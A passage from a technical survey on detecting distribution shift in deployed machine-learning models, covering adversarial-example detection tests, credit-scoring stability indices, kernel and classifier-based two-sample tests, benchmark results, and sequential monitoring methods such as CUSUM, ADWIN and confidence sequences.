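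The averages also don't show that the test detects fewer shifts when altered images are mixed with clean ones. Across all the kinds of shift in the study, the test on output scores, given 50 images, detected 61% of shifts when every image was altered but only 24% when a tenth were.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues had earlier reported better results from small samples in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). They ran a kernel test directly on the inputs, which were digits, features of Android apps or medical measurements. For most combinations of data and attack, 50 altered inputs were enough for the test to detect the difference in all 200 repetitions. But these batches contained only altered inputs, and some of the changes were large. The fast gradient sign attack on MNIST changed the brightness of pixels by up to 27.5% of the full range. The test missed an attack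 on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit, even in samples of 500.

When Carlini and Wagner tried the kernel test on CIFAR-10 photographs, it usually failed to detect adversarial images. Gao, Liu and colleagues reproduced this failure and looked for its causes in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020). The earlier test compared images using a generic, untuned measure of similarity. Gao and colleagues instead compared the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer, and tuned the measure to tell the two samples apart. With 500 images and changes of up to 8 levels, their test detected six kinds of attack more often than existing tests did. It also worked when the outputs came from a different network than the one under attack.

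Gao and colleagues also noted that the standard test assumes independent inputs, but an attacker may produce many altered versions of the same photograph. The dependence between these versions can raise the false-alarm rate above the chosen level, so the researchers changed how the test calculates its p-value.

The newest tests need far fewer images. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) check whether the classifier's features are unusually spread out, and whether they become unstable when the detector adds a little random noise to the images. With ten CIFAR-10 images, all altered by up to 4 levels, their detector raised an alarm in almost every run, compared with 29% of runs for Gao and colleagues' test. They also mixed altered images with clean ones in batches of 50, and the table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm.

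| Altered images among 50 | Gao and colleagues' test | Feature spread alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 78% | 35% |
| 0 | 4% | 6% | 4% |

Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm about as often with ten altered images in the batch as with none. Feature spread alone did better than the combined detector in the batches with the smallest share of altered images, so adding a second measurement doesn't always increase power.

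None of these tests can prove an attack, because benign shifts may also trigger them, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge of their detector. Grosse and colleagues found that mirror images of digits were slightly further from the originals (0.31) than digits with a mild adversarial perturbation were (0.28).

### One altered input among thousands

A test that compares distributions needs a larger batch when a smaller share of the inputs is altered. If that share is $\pi$, the average of any feature moves by only $\pi$ times as much as it would if every input were altered. Chance variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so the batch needed to detect the attack grows roughly as $1/\pi^2$. A test of averages that needs 10 inputs when all of them are altered needs about 100,000 when 1% are, including 1,000 altered inputs.

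Suppose that a batch of 10,000 contains a single altered input, with a feature value three standard deviations from the mean. That input moves the batch average by 0.03 of the average's standard deviation. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, this raises the probability of an alarm from 5% to about 5.3%. The test will almost never flag the batch because of that input, even though the attacker may need only that one wrong answer.

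Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which judges inputs one at a time, may work better when only a tenth of the data has changed. Grosse and colleagues tried one such method by training classifiers with an extra class for adversarial inputs. The classifiers put more than 80% of adversarial inputs in that class on two of three datasets, but accuracy on clean MNIST digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. Zhou and colleagues object that such detectors often depend on the attacks used in training, and do not explicitly control the false-alarm rate.

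False alarms are a major problem when attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 is altered and a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs, it will produce about 100 false alarms for each altered input. A batch test produces far fewer false alarms but cannot identify which inputs are altered.

A system that acts on batch results has to treat every input in a batch alike. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) describes a defence that compares each batch with clean validation data. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the whole batch goes through a network that tries to remove the perturbation before classification. Otherwise, it goes straight to the classifier. Clean inputs that arrive during an attack are therefore processed unnecessarily, and a single altered input in an otherwise clean batch reaches the classifier unchanged.

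An attacker who knows the detector can often defeat it, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge of their own. Rabanser and colleagues say their method is "not put forth as a defense against worst-case adversarial attacks". They intend it for shifts that nobody has designed to escape detection, and they expect that such shifts will very rarely leave the numbers it tests unchanged.

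## Comparing a batch of new data with reference data

To check a batch of new data for shift, an engineer has to decide which numbers to compare, which test to run on them, and how to combine the results of several tests. Choosing the numbers is simplest for a table with columns such as age, income or blood pressure, because the engineer can compare each column directly. For images, sound and text, the engineer first has to turn each input into a short list of numbers.

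### Testing a single column

Banks check whether the people now applying for credit resemble the people whose data went into a credit-scoring model. Their usual measure is the *population stability index*. The analyst divides a column into $B$ bins, such as income bands, and compares the share of reference data in each bin, $p_j$, with the share of new data, $q_j$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} (q_j - p_j)\,\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

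Suppose four income bands each hold 25% of the reference data, and their shares of the new data, from lowest band to highest, are 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. The two middle bands add nothing, so the population stability index is $0.05 \ln 1.2 - 0.05 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.02$. By convention, a value below 0.1, as here, means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and a higher value means action is needed. The index would reach 0.1 if the lowest band's share rose to about 36% and the highest band's fell to about 14%.

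The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* doesn't require bins. Let $F(x)$ be the fraction of values that are at most $x$. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x) \right|$$

In the example, the cumulative shares at the ends of the bands are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% in the reference data and 30%, 55%, 80% and 100% in the new data, so $D = 0.05$. The statistic makes sense only if the values have an order. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where they don't, a column that records whether a customer applied in a branch, online or by phone.

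The *chi-square test* works with or without an order. It compares the observed count in each bin, $O_j$, with the count $E_j$ that the reference shares predict for $n$ new cases:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{(O_j - E_j)^2}{E_j} = n \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{(q_j - p_j)^2}{p_j}$$

With 200 new cases, the expected count based on the reference shares is 50 in each band, and the actual counts are 60, 50, 50 and 40. The statistic is $100/50 + 100/50 = 4$. When nothing has changed, a chi-square statistic for four bands averages 3 and exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time, so a value of 4 is unremarkable. But with 20,000 new cases in the same proportions, the statistic is 400.

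| | 200 new cases | 20,000 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value of that statistic needed for significance at 0.05 | 0.096 | 0.0096 |
| Chi-square statistic | 4 | 400 |
| Chi-square p-value | 0.26 | about 10⁻⁸⁶ |

These calculations treat the reference shares as exact. If the reference data are a sample of 200 cases, their shares also vary by chance, and the two-sample chi-square test gives a statistic of only 2. The significance limits for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic assume ungrouped, continuous values. For grouped data, du Pisanie and colleagues estimate critical values by simulation, drawing many samples from the reference shares and recording how large the statistic gets by chance.

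### Statistical significance and the size of a change

The two columns of the table show identical shares, but the chi-square test rejects the hypothesis of no change only for the larger sample. With these shares, the change is significant at the 0.05 level from about 390 cases. A significance test on a large dataset will therefore flag trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although they expect most practitioners to regard the population as stable.

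The stability index avoids this problem because its customary limits do not depend on sample size, but those limits have a weak basis. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index and its limits to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis, who presented them in an example without stating a hypothesis or tying them to a particular size of change. Yurdakul and Naranjo write in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that the industry applies the limits "without reference to statistical type I or type II error rates", the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

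In small samples, the index often exceeds the limits by chance. When nothing has changed, it averages about $(B-1)/n$ for $B$ bins and $n$ cases, which is 0.18 for ten bins and 50 cases. Potgieter and colleagues simulated this situation and found that 24% of samples had an index of at least 0.25, the level at which the model would be rebuilt. They also simulated a change with a true index of 0.1. The measured index reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 cases, but in only 0.03% of samples of 500.

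Potgieter and colleagues treat the last figure as a weakness of the index. That seems harsh, since a measure whose true value is 0.1 should stay below 0.25. The more serious objection is that nobody has shown that a given model needs attention at 0.25 rather than at 0.05 or 0.5.

Yurdakul and Naranjo instead favour limits that depend on the sample size. With four bins and reference and new samples of equal size, the 5% limit is 0.078 for 200 cases in each sample and 0.00078 for 20,000. This controls the false-alarm rate but makes the index behave like the chi-square test. The example's value of 0.02 is below the limit with 200 cases but 26 times the limit with 20,000.

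**Effect-size limits** set a minimum change that doesn't depend on the number of cases. Du Pisanie and colleagues divide the change in each bin's share by $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, then average the results with the reference shares as weights. Their measure is 0.01 for the change in the share of men and 0.058 for the income example, both under their suggested limit of 0.1. That limit comes from a few simulated examples, so it is not much better supported than Lewis's. It also fails in small samples, because chance alone produces an average value of 0.11 with 50 cases.

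**Fixed subsamples** keep the number of cases in the significance test constant. With 200 of the 20,000 cases drawn at random, the chi-square test detects the change in the income example in about 36% of draws, and a larger change, to 33%, 25%, 25% and 17%, in nearly 80%. The subsample size therefore roughly determines how large a change must be for the test to usually detect it. But this leaves out 99% of the data, and a second draw can reverse the result.

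**Tests of a minimum difference** replace the hypothesis of no change with the hypothesis that no bin's share has changed by more than a tolerance $\delta$. Potgieter and colleagues work out how large the chi-square statistic could get if every share moved by the full tolerance, and raise an alarm only above that level. With 20,000 cases and a tolerance of three percentage points, the 5% limit is about 350, so the statistic of 400 in the income example raises an alarm. With a tolerance of five points, the limit is about 900 and there is no alarm.

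This test can miss changes that exceed the tolerance. With a tolerance of four points, the limit is about 590, so the income example still passes even though two of its shares moved by five points. It passes because the limit allows for movement in all four bins, and only two moved.

The setting that Potgieter and colleagues recommend also brings back the original problem. They make $\delta$ proportional to the standard error of a bin's share, partly because the approximation behind the test requires small deviations, so the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. For the income example, the limit stays at about 11 for any sample size, so a sample of 200 cases passes and one of 20,000 fails, as in the ordinary test. In their bank data, a portfolio of 10,000 customers got the most severe rating with a stability index of only 0.0045.

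Setting a tolerance in percentage points in advance avoids this, and the engineer can check the resulting limit by simulation. Of these remedies, it is the only one that allows for chance, uses all the data and requires the team to decide what size of change matters. An effect-size limit is simpler and works about as well on large samples, but on small samples it must be combined with a significance test.

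### Combining tests on many columns

Testing each column of a 50-column table separately takes 50 tests. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the columns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the engineer reports a shift only if some column has a p-value below $0.05/50 = 0.001$. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% even when the columns are related to one another, as age and income usually are.

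The stricter threshold lowers the test's power. In the income example, the chi-square statistic now has to reach 16.3 instead of 7.8, which takes about 810 cases instead of 390.

Column-by-column tests also cannot detect a change in how the columns relate. Suppose two yes-or-no columns always agree in the reference data and always disagree in the new data, while each remains half yes and half no. Every test on a single column will pass, although no new row matches any reference row.

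Real data can change in a similar way. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, compared nine variables from heart patients in Cleveland and Hungary with the same variables from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. Plots of the individual variables looked similar, though a formal test might have found differences. Yet a small neural network's score for ranking patients by risk fell from 0.85 to 0.42, where random guessing would score 0.5.

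### Why raw images, sound and text defeat these tests

Testing each of the roughly 150,000 input values of a colour photograph separately gives a Bonferroni threshold of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Single pixels also carry little information about content, since the same dog can appear anywhere in the frame. Tests that compare whole images avoid the Bonferroni correction but, as Berkowitz explains, need too many samples to be practical when each input has so many values.

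The usual solution is to run each input through a neural network that produces a much shorter list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and to test the embeddings. For speech, Berkowitz uses the networks Wav2Vec and TRILL, which learned general features of sound without labels. They turn a recording into a sequence of embeddings, one for each short stretch of sound, and the pipeline averages the sequence into a single list whose size doesn't depend on the recording's length. Text embeddings work similarly.

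Berkowitz adds that a measure based on knowledge of the problem may do better than a general test. For example, an engineer worried about background noise can estimate the signal-to-noise ratio directly.

### Three tests for embeddings and model outputs

*Maximum mean discrepancy* compares two sets of embeddings as wholes. It starts from a *kernel*, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs from 0 to 1. A common choice is

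$$\kappa(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / \sigma}$$

where $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between two embeddings and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Engineers often base $\sigma$ on the median distance between points in the data. The squared discrepancy is then the average similarity within the reference data, plus the average similarity within the new data, minus twice the average similarity between the two:

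$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \overline{\kappa}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\overline{\kappa}_{\text{ref,new}}$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, a new input is on average as similar to the reference inputs as they are to each other, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within one set, 0.58 within the other and 0.50 between the two, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

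A *permutation test* checks whether such a value could arise by chance. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, pools 200 reference images with 200 new ones, splits the pool at random into two groups of 200, and computes the discrepancy between them. It repeats the random split 999 times. The p-value is (1 + *k*)/1,000, where *k* is the number of splits with a discrepancy at least as large as the original.

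The shuffling assumes the inputs are independent. Four mammograms from one examination are not independent, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, keep the images from each examination together when they shuffle. Computing time is another constraint, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size.

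A *domain classifier* detects shift by predicting whether an input came from the reference data or the new data. An engineer splits each set in half, trains the classifier on the first halves, and tests it on the second halves. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than chance. With 100 test inputs, half from each set, it must classify at least 61 correctly for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level.

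This test has trouble with small samples. With only ten reference images and ten new ones, the classifier trains on ten images and must classify nine of the other ten correctly for the test to detect a shift. But the test can also pick out the inputs that look most characteristic of the new data, as it did with the slanted sixes in MNIST.

*Black-box shift detection* compares the deployed model's outputs on the new data with its outputs on the reference data. It is called "black-box" because it doesn't need access to the model's internal workings. For example, a classifier with ten classes gives each input one score per class. The engineer runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the ten scores and applies the Bonferroni correction, so a test indicates a shift only if its p-value is below 0.005. A coarser version runs a chi-square test on the predicted classes alone.

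The method relies on a result by Lipton and colleagues about label shift. Suppose a model predicts "flu" for 90% of flu patients and 10% of other patients. If 20% of patients have flu, the model will predict "flu" for 26% of all patients. If 30% have flu, it will predict "flu" for 34%, so the change is visible in the predictions. A model that predicted "flu" for half of each group would predict it for 50% of patients in both cases, so the change would not be visible.

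This guarantee does not hold for other kinds of shift. Many different inputs produce the same scores, so a change among those inputs will go undetected.

### The benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Besides the adversarial perturbations, they added noise to images, rotated, moved and enlarged them, removed images of one class, and combined some of these changes. As before, each change affected 10%, 50% or all of the images in question. The table shows the percentage of shifts detected at a significance level of 0.05.

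| Numbers tested | Test | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Per dimension | 3 | 26 | 36 | 47 | 54 | 72 |
| Principal components | Per dimension | 11 | 30 | 36 | 46 | 54 | 63 |
| Random projection | Per dimension | 15 | 23 | 27 | 42 | 55 | 68 |
| Untrained autoencoder | Per dimension | 12 | 27 | 33 | 49 | 56 | 77 |
| Trained autoencoder | Per dimension | 18 | 31 | 38 | 47 | 55 | 69 |
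| Output scores | Per dimension | 19 | 47 | 47 | 65 | 70 | 79 |
| Predicted classes | Chi-square | 3 | 12 | 22 | 40 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier's answers | Binomial | 1 | 11 | 21 | 42 | 51 | 67 |
| Raw pixels | Kernel | 14 | 22 | 28 | 44 | 55 | – |
| Principal components | Kernel | 15 | 33 | 38 | 46 | 55 | – |
| Random projection | Kernel | 12 | 23 | 31 | 44 | 54 | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | Kernel | 20 | 40 | 43 | 53 | 61 | – |
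| Trained autoencoder | Kernel | 18 | 37 | 38 | 52 | 59 | – |
| Output scores | Kernel | 16 | 25 | 35 | 47 | 50 | – |

"Per dimension" means a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number with the Bonferroni correction, and "kernel" means maximum mean discrepancy. Principal components are the combinations of pixels along which images vary most, and a random projection mixes pixels with random weights. These two methods and the autoencoders each reduced an image to 32 numbers. Rabanser and colleagues ran the kernel tests on at most 1,000 images because of the computation they require.

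The per-dimension test on output scores was the best method overall, and another method narrowly beat it only at the smallest sample size. Using only the predicted class loses much of the information in the scores and lowers the detection rate at 100 images from 47% to 22%. The domain classifier was nearly useless at 10 images and still weak at 100, but it overtook several other methods at 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing each number separately worked about as well as testing them jointly, despite the severe correction for multiple testing.

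Some shifts were much harder to detect than others. With 100 images, the output-score test detected 70% of the strongest rotations, movements and enlargements but only 7% of the cases where images of one class were missing. The low rate for missing images is not surprising, because removing a tenth of the images from one of ten equal classes only reduces that class's share from 10% to about 9%. Very faint noise was detected only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

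Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to find.

| Share of images affected | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The percentages are averages over an arbitrary mix of shifts, so they can be used to compare methods but not to predict how often a detector will succeed elsewhere. They also date from 2019 and come from two datasets of tiny images.

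### What later comparisons have changed

Later studies mostly agree that tests on output scores are good at detecting a change in the mix of classes, but have found that they can miss many other shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues tested shift detection on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. When they changed the proportion of women among the chest X-ray patients, the output-score test detected less than 5% of the shifts, no more than the false-alarm rate. When they changed the mix of mammography scanners, it detected 25% of the shifts with 250 examinations, while kernel tests on embeddings from trained networks detected at least 80%.

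A likely reason is that a network trained to find pneumonia learns to ignore features that don't help with that task, including many differences between men and women. Roschewitz and colleagues got much better results with embeddings from *self-supervised* networks, which learn from images without labels and so keep more detail. With 250 images, kernel tests on these embeddings detected 85% of the changes in the proportion of women, and with 1,000 they detected all. A self-supervised network trained on everyday photographs worked about as well as one trained on medical images, so a hospital may not have to train its own.

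The embedding tests detected less than half of the changes in how common a disease was. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore ran them together with the output-score test and applied one Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. With 1,000 images, the combination detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift. False alarms stayed near 5% except on the mammograms, where the output-score test raised somewhat more.

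The domain classifier has also done better than the 2019 results suggested, given enough data. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested it on a collection of 130,486 retinal photographs against output scores and a version of maximum mean discrepancy with a learned kernel. The classifier performed best overall. With 1,000 training images, it detected a change in image quality 81% of the time from 100 test images and every time from 500. The learned kernel detected the change 15% and 42% of the time, respectively.

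It was also the only method that detected a change in the proportion of men and women, which is not visible in retinal photographs. It detected this change 79% of the time, but needed 30,000 training images from each population in addition to the 500 test images. A clinic that photographs 100 patients a day would take 300 days to collect 30,000 images. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier benchmark, in which the domain classifier had to learn from half of a small sample.

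More sensitive tests also raise more alarms about harmless changes. *When to Trust a PFN* compared several tests on batches of 128 from 14 datasets, using modern embeddings for the images and text. Seven of the datasets had a harmful shift and seven had a benign one, and the averages below are over each group.

| Test | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Per-dimension tests on output scores | 88% | 53% |
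| Per-dimension tests on embeddings | 90% | 63% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 83% |

Maximum mean discrepancy had a detection rate for harmful shifts six percentage points higher than that of the output scores, but its alarm rate on benign shifts was 30 points higher. *When to Trust a PFN* suggests that output scores are still a first choice over modern embeddings for detecting harmful shifts.

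Badea and colleagues showed why embedding tests raise so many more alarms. They changed the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to within rounding error. The test on internal features detected all six of these changes, and the test on outputs detected none. When they altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, the alarm rates were 97% for the features and 52% for the outputs. Neither classifier had met the accuracy standard they set in advance, so those two rates may not carry over to better models. The reason for the gap is algebraic, however, and applies to any classifier whose final layer ignores some of its features.

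## Monitoring continuously without piling up false alarms

A two-sample test at the 0.05 level, run once on unchanged data, gives a false alarm 5% of the time. But a deployed model needs checking every day. If the daily batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%, and the average number in a year is about 18. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that a team checking its model's probabilities daily at this level will almost certainly see false alarms within a year.

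Rules of thumb can raise far more false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring a 14-column table in which nothing changed. With a rule-of-thumb limit of 0.2, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 cases a day, and on an average of 1.6 days when there were 200.

Statisticians have developed *sequential* methods for data that keep arriving. Some control the average time between false alarms, while others limit the chance that a false alarm ever occurs.

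### Why repeated tests go wrong

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate the problem with simulated draws that equal 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. They compute an ordinary lower confidence bound on the mean from the first $t$ draws, at the 0.1 level. The bound is the average of those draws minus $1.28\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{t}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A bound above the true mean of 0.6 is an error, equivalent to a false alarm.

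When each sample size was tested with a new sample and a single check, the error rate stayed at about 10%, as intended. The next test simulated 1,000 sequences of up to 1,000 draws, recomputed the bound as the data arrived, and counted a sequence as an error if the bound had ever been above 0.6. This error rate quickly exceeded 10%, because the average fluctuates by chance and each check is another opportunity to find it at an extreme. If monitoring never ends, the ordinary bound is certain to fail eventually.

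The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried giving the $i$-th check a level of $0.1/2^i$, and also a level of $0.6 / (\pi^2 i^2)$. Both series sum to 0.1, so the overall error rate stays within the limit, but the bounds become much looser. With a check every 25 draws, the 40th check comes at the 1,000th draw. At that point, the bound is about 0.02 below the average without a correction, 0.06 below with the second correction, and 0.11 below with the first. Under the first correction, the gap hardly shrinks as data accumulate, because the level halves at each check, which largely offsets the benefit of the extra data.

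A team that knows how many checks it will make can divide the significance level equally among them. For a year of daily one-sided tests, each test's level is 0.05/365, or about 0.00014, and each batch must be about three times as large as at 0.05 to keep 80% power. But testing each day's batch alone discards the evidence from earlier days, so a small shift can fall just short of the threshold every day for months.

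### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, carries evidence forward. To detect an increase in a quantity $x$ with a known normal mean $\mu$, the engineer computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the sum fall on average while nothing has changed, and the maximum with zero stops it from going negative, so a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm. A second sum, with the sign of $x_t - \mu$ reversed, detects decreases.

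The reviewer who checks 200 predictions a day normally finds 10 errors, with a standard deviation of about 3. Suppose $k = 1.5$, $h = 12$, and the model's error rate rises from 5% to 7% on day 5.

| Day | Errors found | Errors − 10 − 1.5 | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 15 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
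| 8 | 13 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 15 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 14 | 2.5 | 14.0 |

The alarm comes on day 10, the sixth day of the shift. No day reached 16 errors, the threshold a separate daily test would need to keep its false-alarm rate below 5%.

The best $k$ is half the shift the engineer wants to catch. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, this choice gives the shortest delay in detecting that shift among all charts with the same rate of false alarms.

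The *average run length* is the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed, because any alarm is then false, and short after a shift, when it measures the detection delay. These figures come from a table of run lengths for one-sided charts published by the statistical software company SAS. The shifts, $k$ and $h$ are in standard deviations, and $k$ is 0.5.

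| Size of shift | Average run length, $h = 4$ | Average run length, $h = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 335 | 931 |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Raising $h$ from 4 to 5 nearly triples the average time between false alarms and delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two observations. After such a shift, the sum rises by an average of 0.5 per observation, so it takes two more observations to rise by one. The added delay is longer for smaller shifts, because the sum then has little or no upward trend.

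Another software maker, JMP, compares a two-sided CUSUM with the usual chart of individual observations, which raises an alarm when one value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after 10.4 observations on average, compared with 44 for the simpler chart, and gives fewer false alarms. The simpler chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations.

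The average time to a false alarm can mislead, because many false alarms come earlier. In a simulation by the statistical software company SigmaXL, a CUSUM with an average run length of about 370 observations had a median of 255. A daily monitor that runs an average of 931 days before a false alarm still has roughly a one-in-three chance of raising one in its first year.

These run lengths also assume independent, normally distributed observations with a known mean and standard deviation. In its original form, CUSUM requires knowing the distributions before and after the change. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) call this a weakness in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, and instead apply *change-point models* to a classifier's confidence in its answers. These models try every way of splitting the sequence so far into an earlier and a later part, and compare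 the two parts with a standard statistical test. The threshold adjusts so that the chance of a false alarm at each step, given none before, stays at a chosen $\alpha$. The average time to a false alarm is then $1/\alpha$ steps.

### Windows that adjust themselves

Other detectors compare two stretches of recent data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review, explains that large windows can miss rapid changes, while small ones may miss gradual ones. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a detector that sets its own window size. It keeps a window of recent values, often a record of whether each prediction was right, and compares the averages of the window's older and newer parts at many possible splits. The window grows until the two averages at some split differ by more than a limit based on the sizes of the parts,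 and then ADWIN drops the oldest data.

The limit assumes that values are independent and fall within a fixed range. It bounds the false-alarm probability only at each step, so false alarms still accumulate over the life of the monitor.

ADWIN's record in experiments is mixed. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested several detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 observations. At default settings, ADWIN had a false-alarm rate of 18% and missed 60% of the changes in one kind of stream. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) used ADWIN to decide when to retrain models. On payment data in which 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, false alarms used up the whole retraining budget in 51 of 54 configurations.

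Dasari also says ADWIN cannot detect gradual drift, whereas *FLAME* (2024) says it can, because its window can grow long enough to reveal slow changes. They may disagree because Dasari capped the window at 500 observations, while the gradual change in the simulated data took 1,000.

### Bounds that hold at all times

A 95% confidence interval covers the true value 95% of the time at one sample size chosen in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, one for each sample size, that satisfies a stronger condition:

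$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for every } t \ge 1) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\theta$ is the quantity of interest, such as the model's error rate. The probability that any interval in the series misses $\theta$ is at most $\alpha$, so an engineer can check the intervals after every observation and stop at any time.

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals because they must stay valid however often the data are checked. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give a formula for the width when the data are normal with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 observations, the 95% sequence extends 0.13 on either side of the average, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary interval. After a million observations, it is still only about 2.2 times as wide as the ordinary interval. Confidence sequences also underlie tests that track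 a model's risk directly, which the next section covers.

An engineer can detect a change by waiting until the current interval in the sequence no longer overlaps an earlier one. The chance that this ever happens without a change is at most $\alpha$. But each interval uses all the data since monitoring began, so a long period without a change dilutes the evidence of a later one. Shekhar and Ramdas show that the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations before the change.

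One solution is to build a second, backward confidence sequence at every step, starting from the newest observation and working towards the oldest. The detector raises an alarm when the forward and backward sequences are inconsistent. The limit on the detection delay no longer grows with the length of the period before the shift, but false alarms will eventually occur. The average time to a false alarm is at least $1/(2\alpha) - 3/2$ observations, or about 500 for $\alpha = 0.001$.

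In one of their simulated runs, the mean moved by 0.4 standard deviations after observation 800, and the backward method took 464 more observations to raise an alarm. A CUSUM with $h = 5$ detects a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in about 38 observations and one of 0.25 in about 140. However, the CUSUM is given the original mean, which the backward method must estimate from the data.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

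Many recent confidence sequences and sequential tests are based on a betting argument. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new observation at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. The gambler cannot borrow, so their wealth never falls below zero. If nothing has changed, no strategy can make a profit on average, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

*Ville's inequality* puts a number on this evidence. If $M_t$ is the gambler's wealth after $t$ bets, then in a fair game

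$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

The gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, stopping at $20 would leave the gambler with more than the starting $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Setting the alarm at $20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, and setting it at $100 keeps it to at most 1%, however long monitoring lasts. Mathematicians call wealth in a fair game a *martingale*.

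*Conformal test martingales*, which Vovk and colleagues developed, apply this idea to a deployed model. They test whether the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from the same distribution. They process each new case in three steps.

1. A score measures how strange the case is, for example by how far the model's prediction was from the right answer.
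2. The *conformal p-value* is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are larger than the new score, with ties broken at random. If exactly four of 99 earlier scores are larger, the p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05. For exchangeable data, p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. The gambler bets on the p-value. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth by $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$, where $\epsilon$ is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet.

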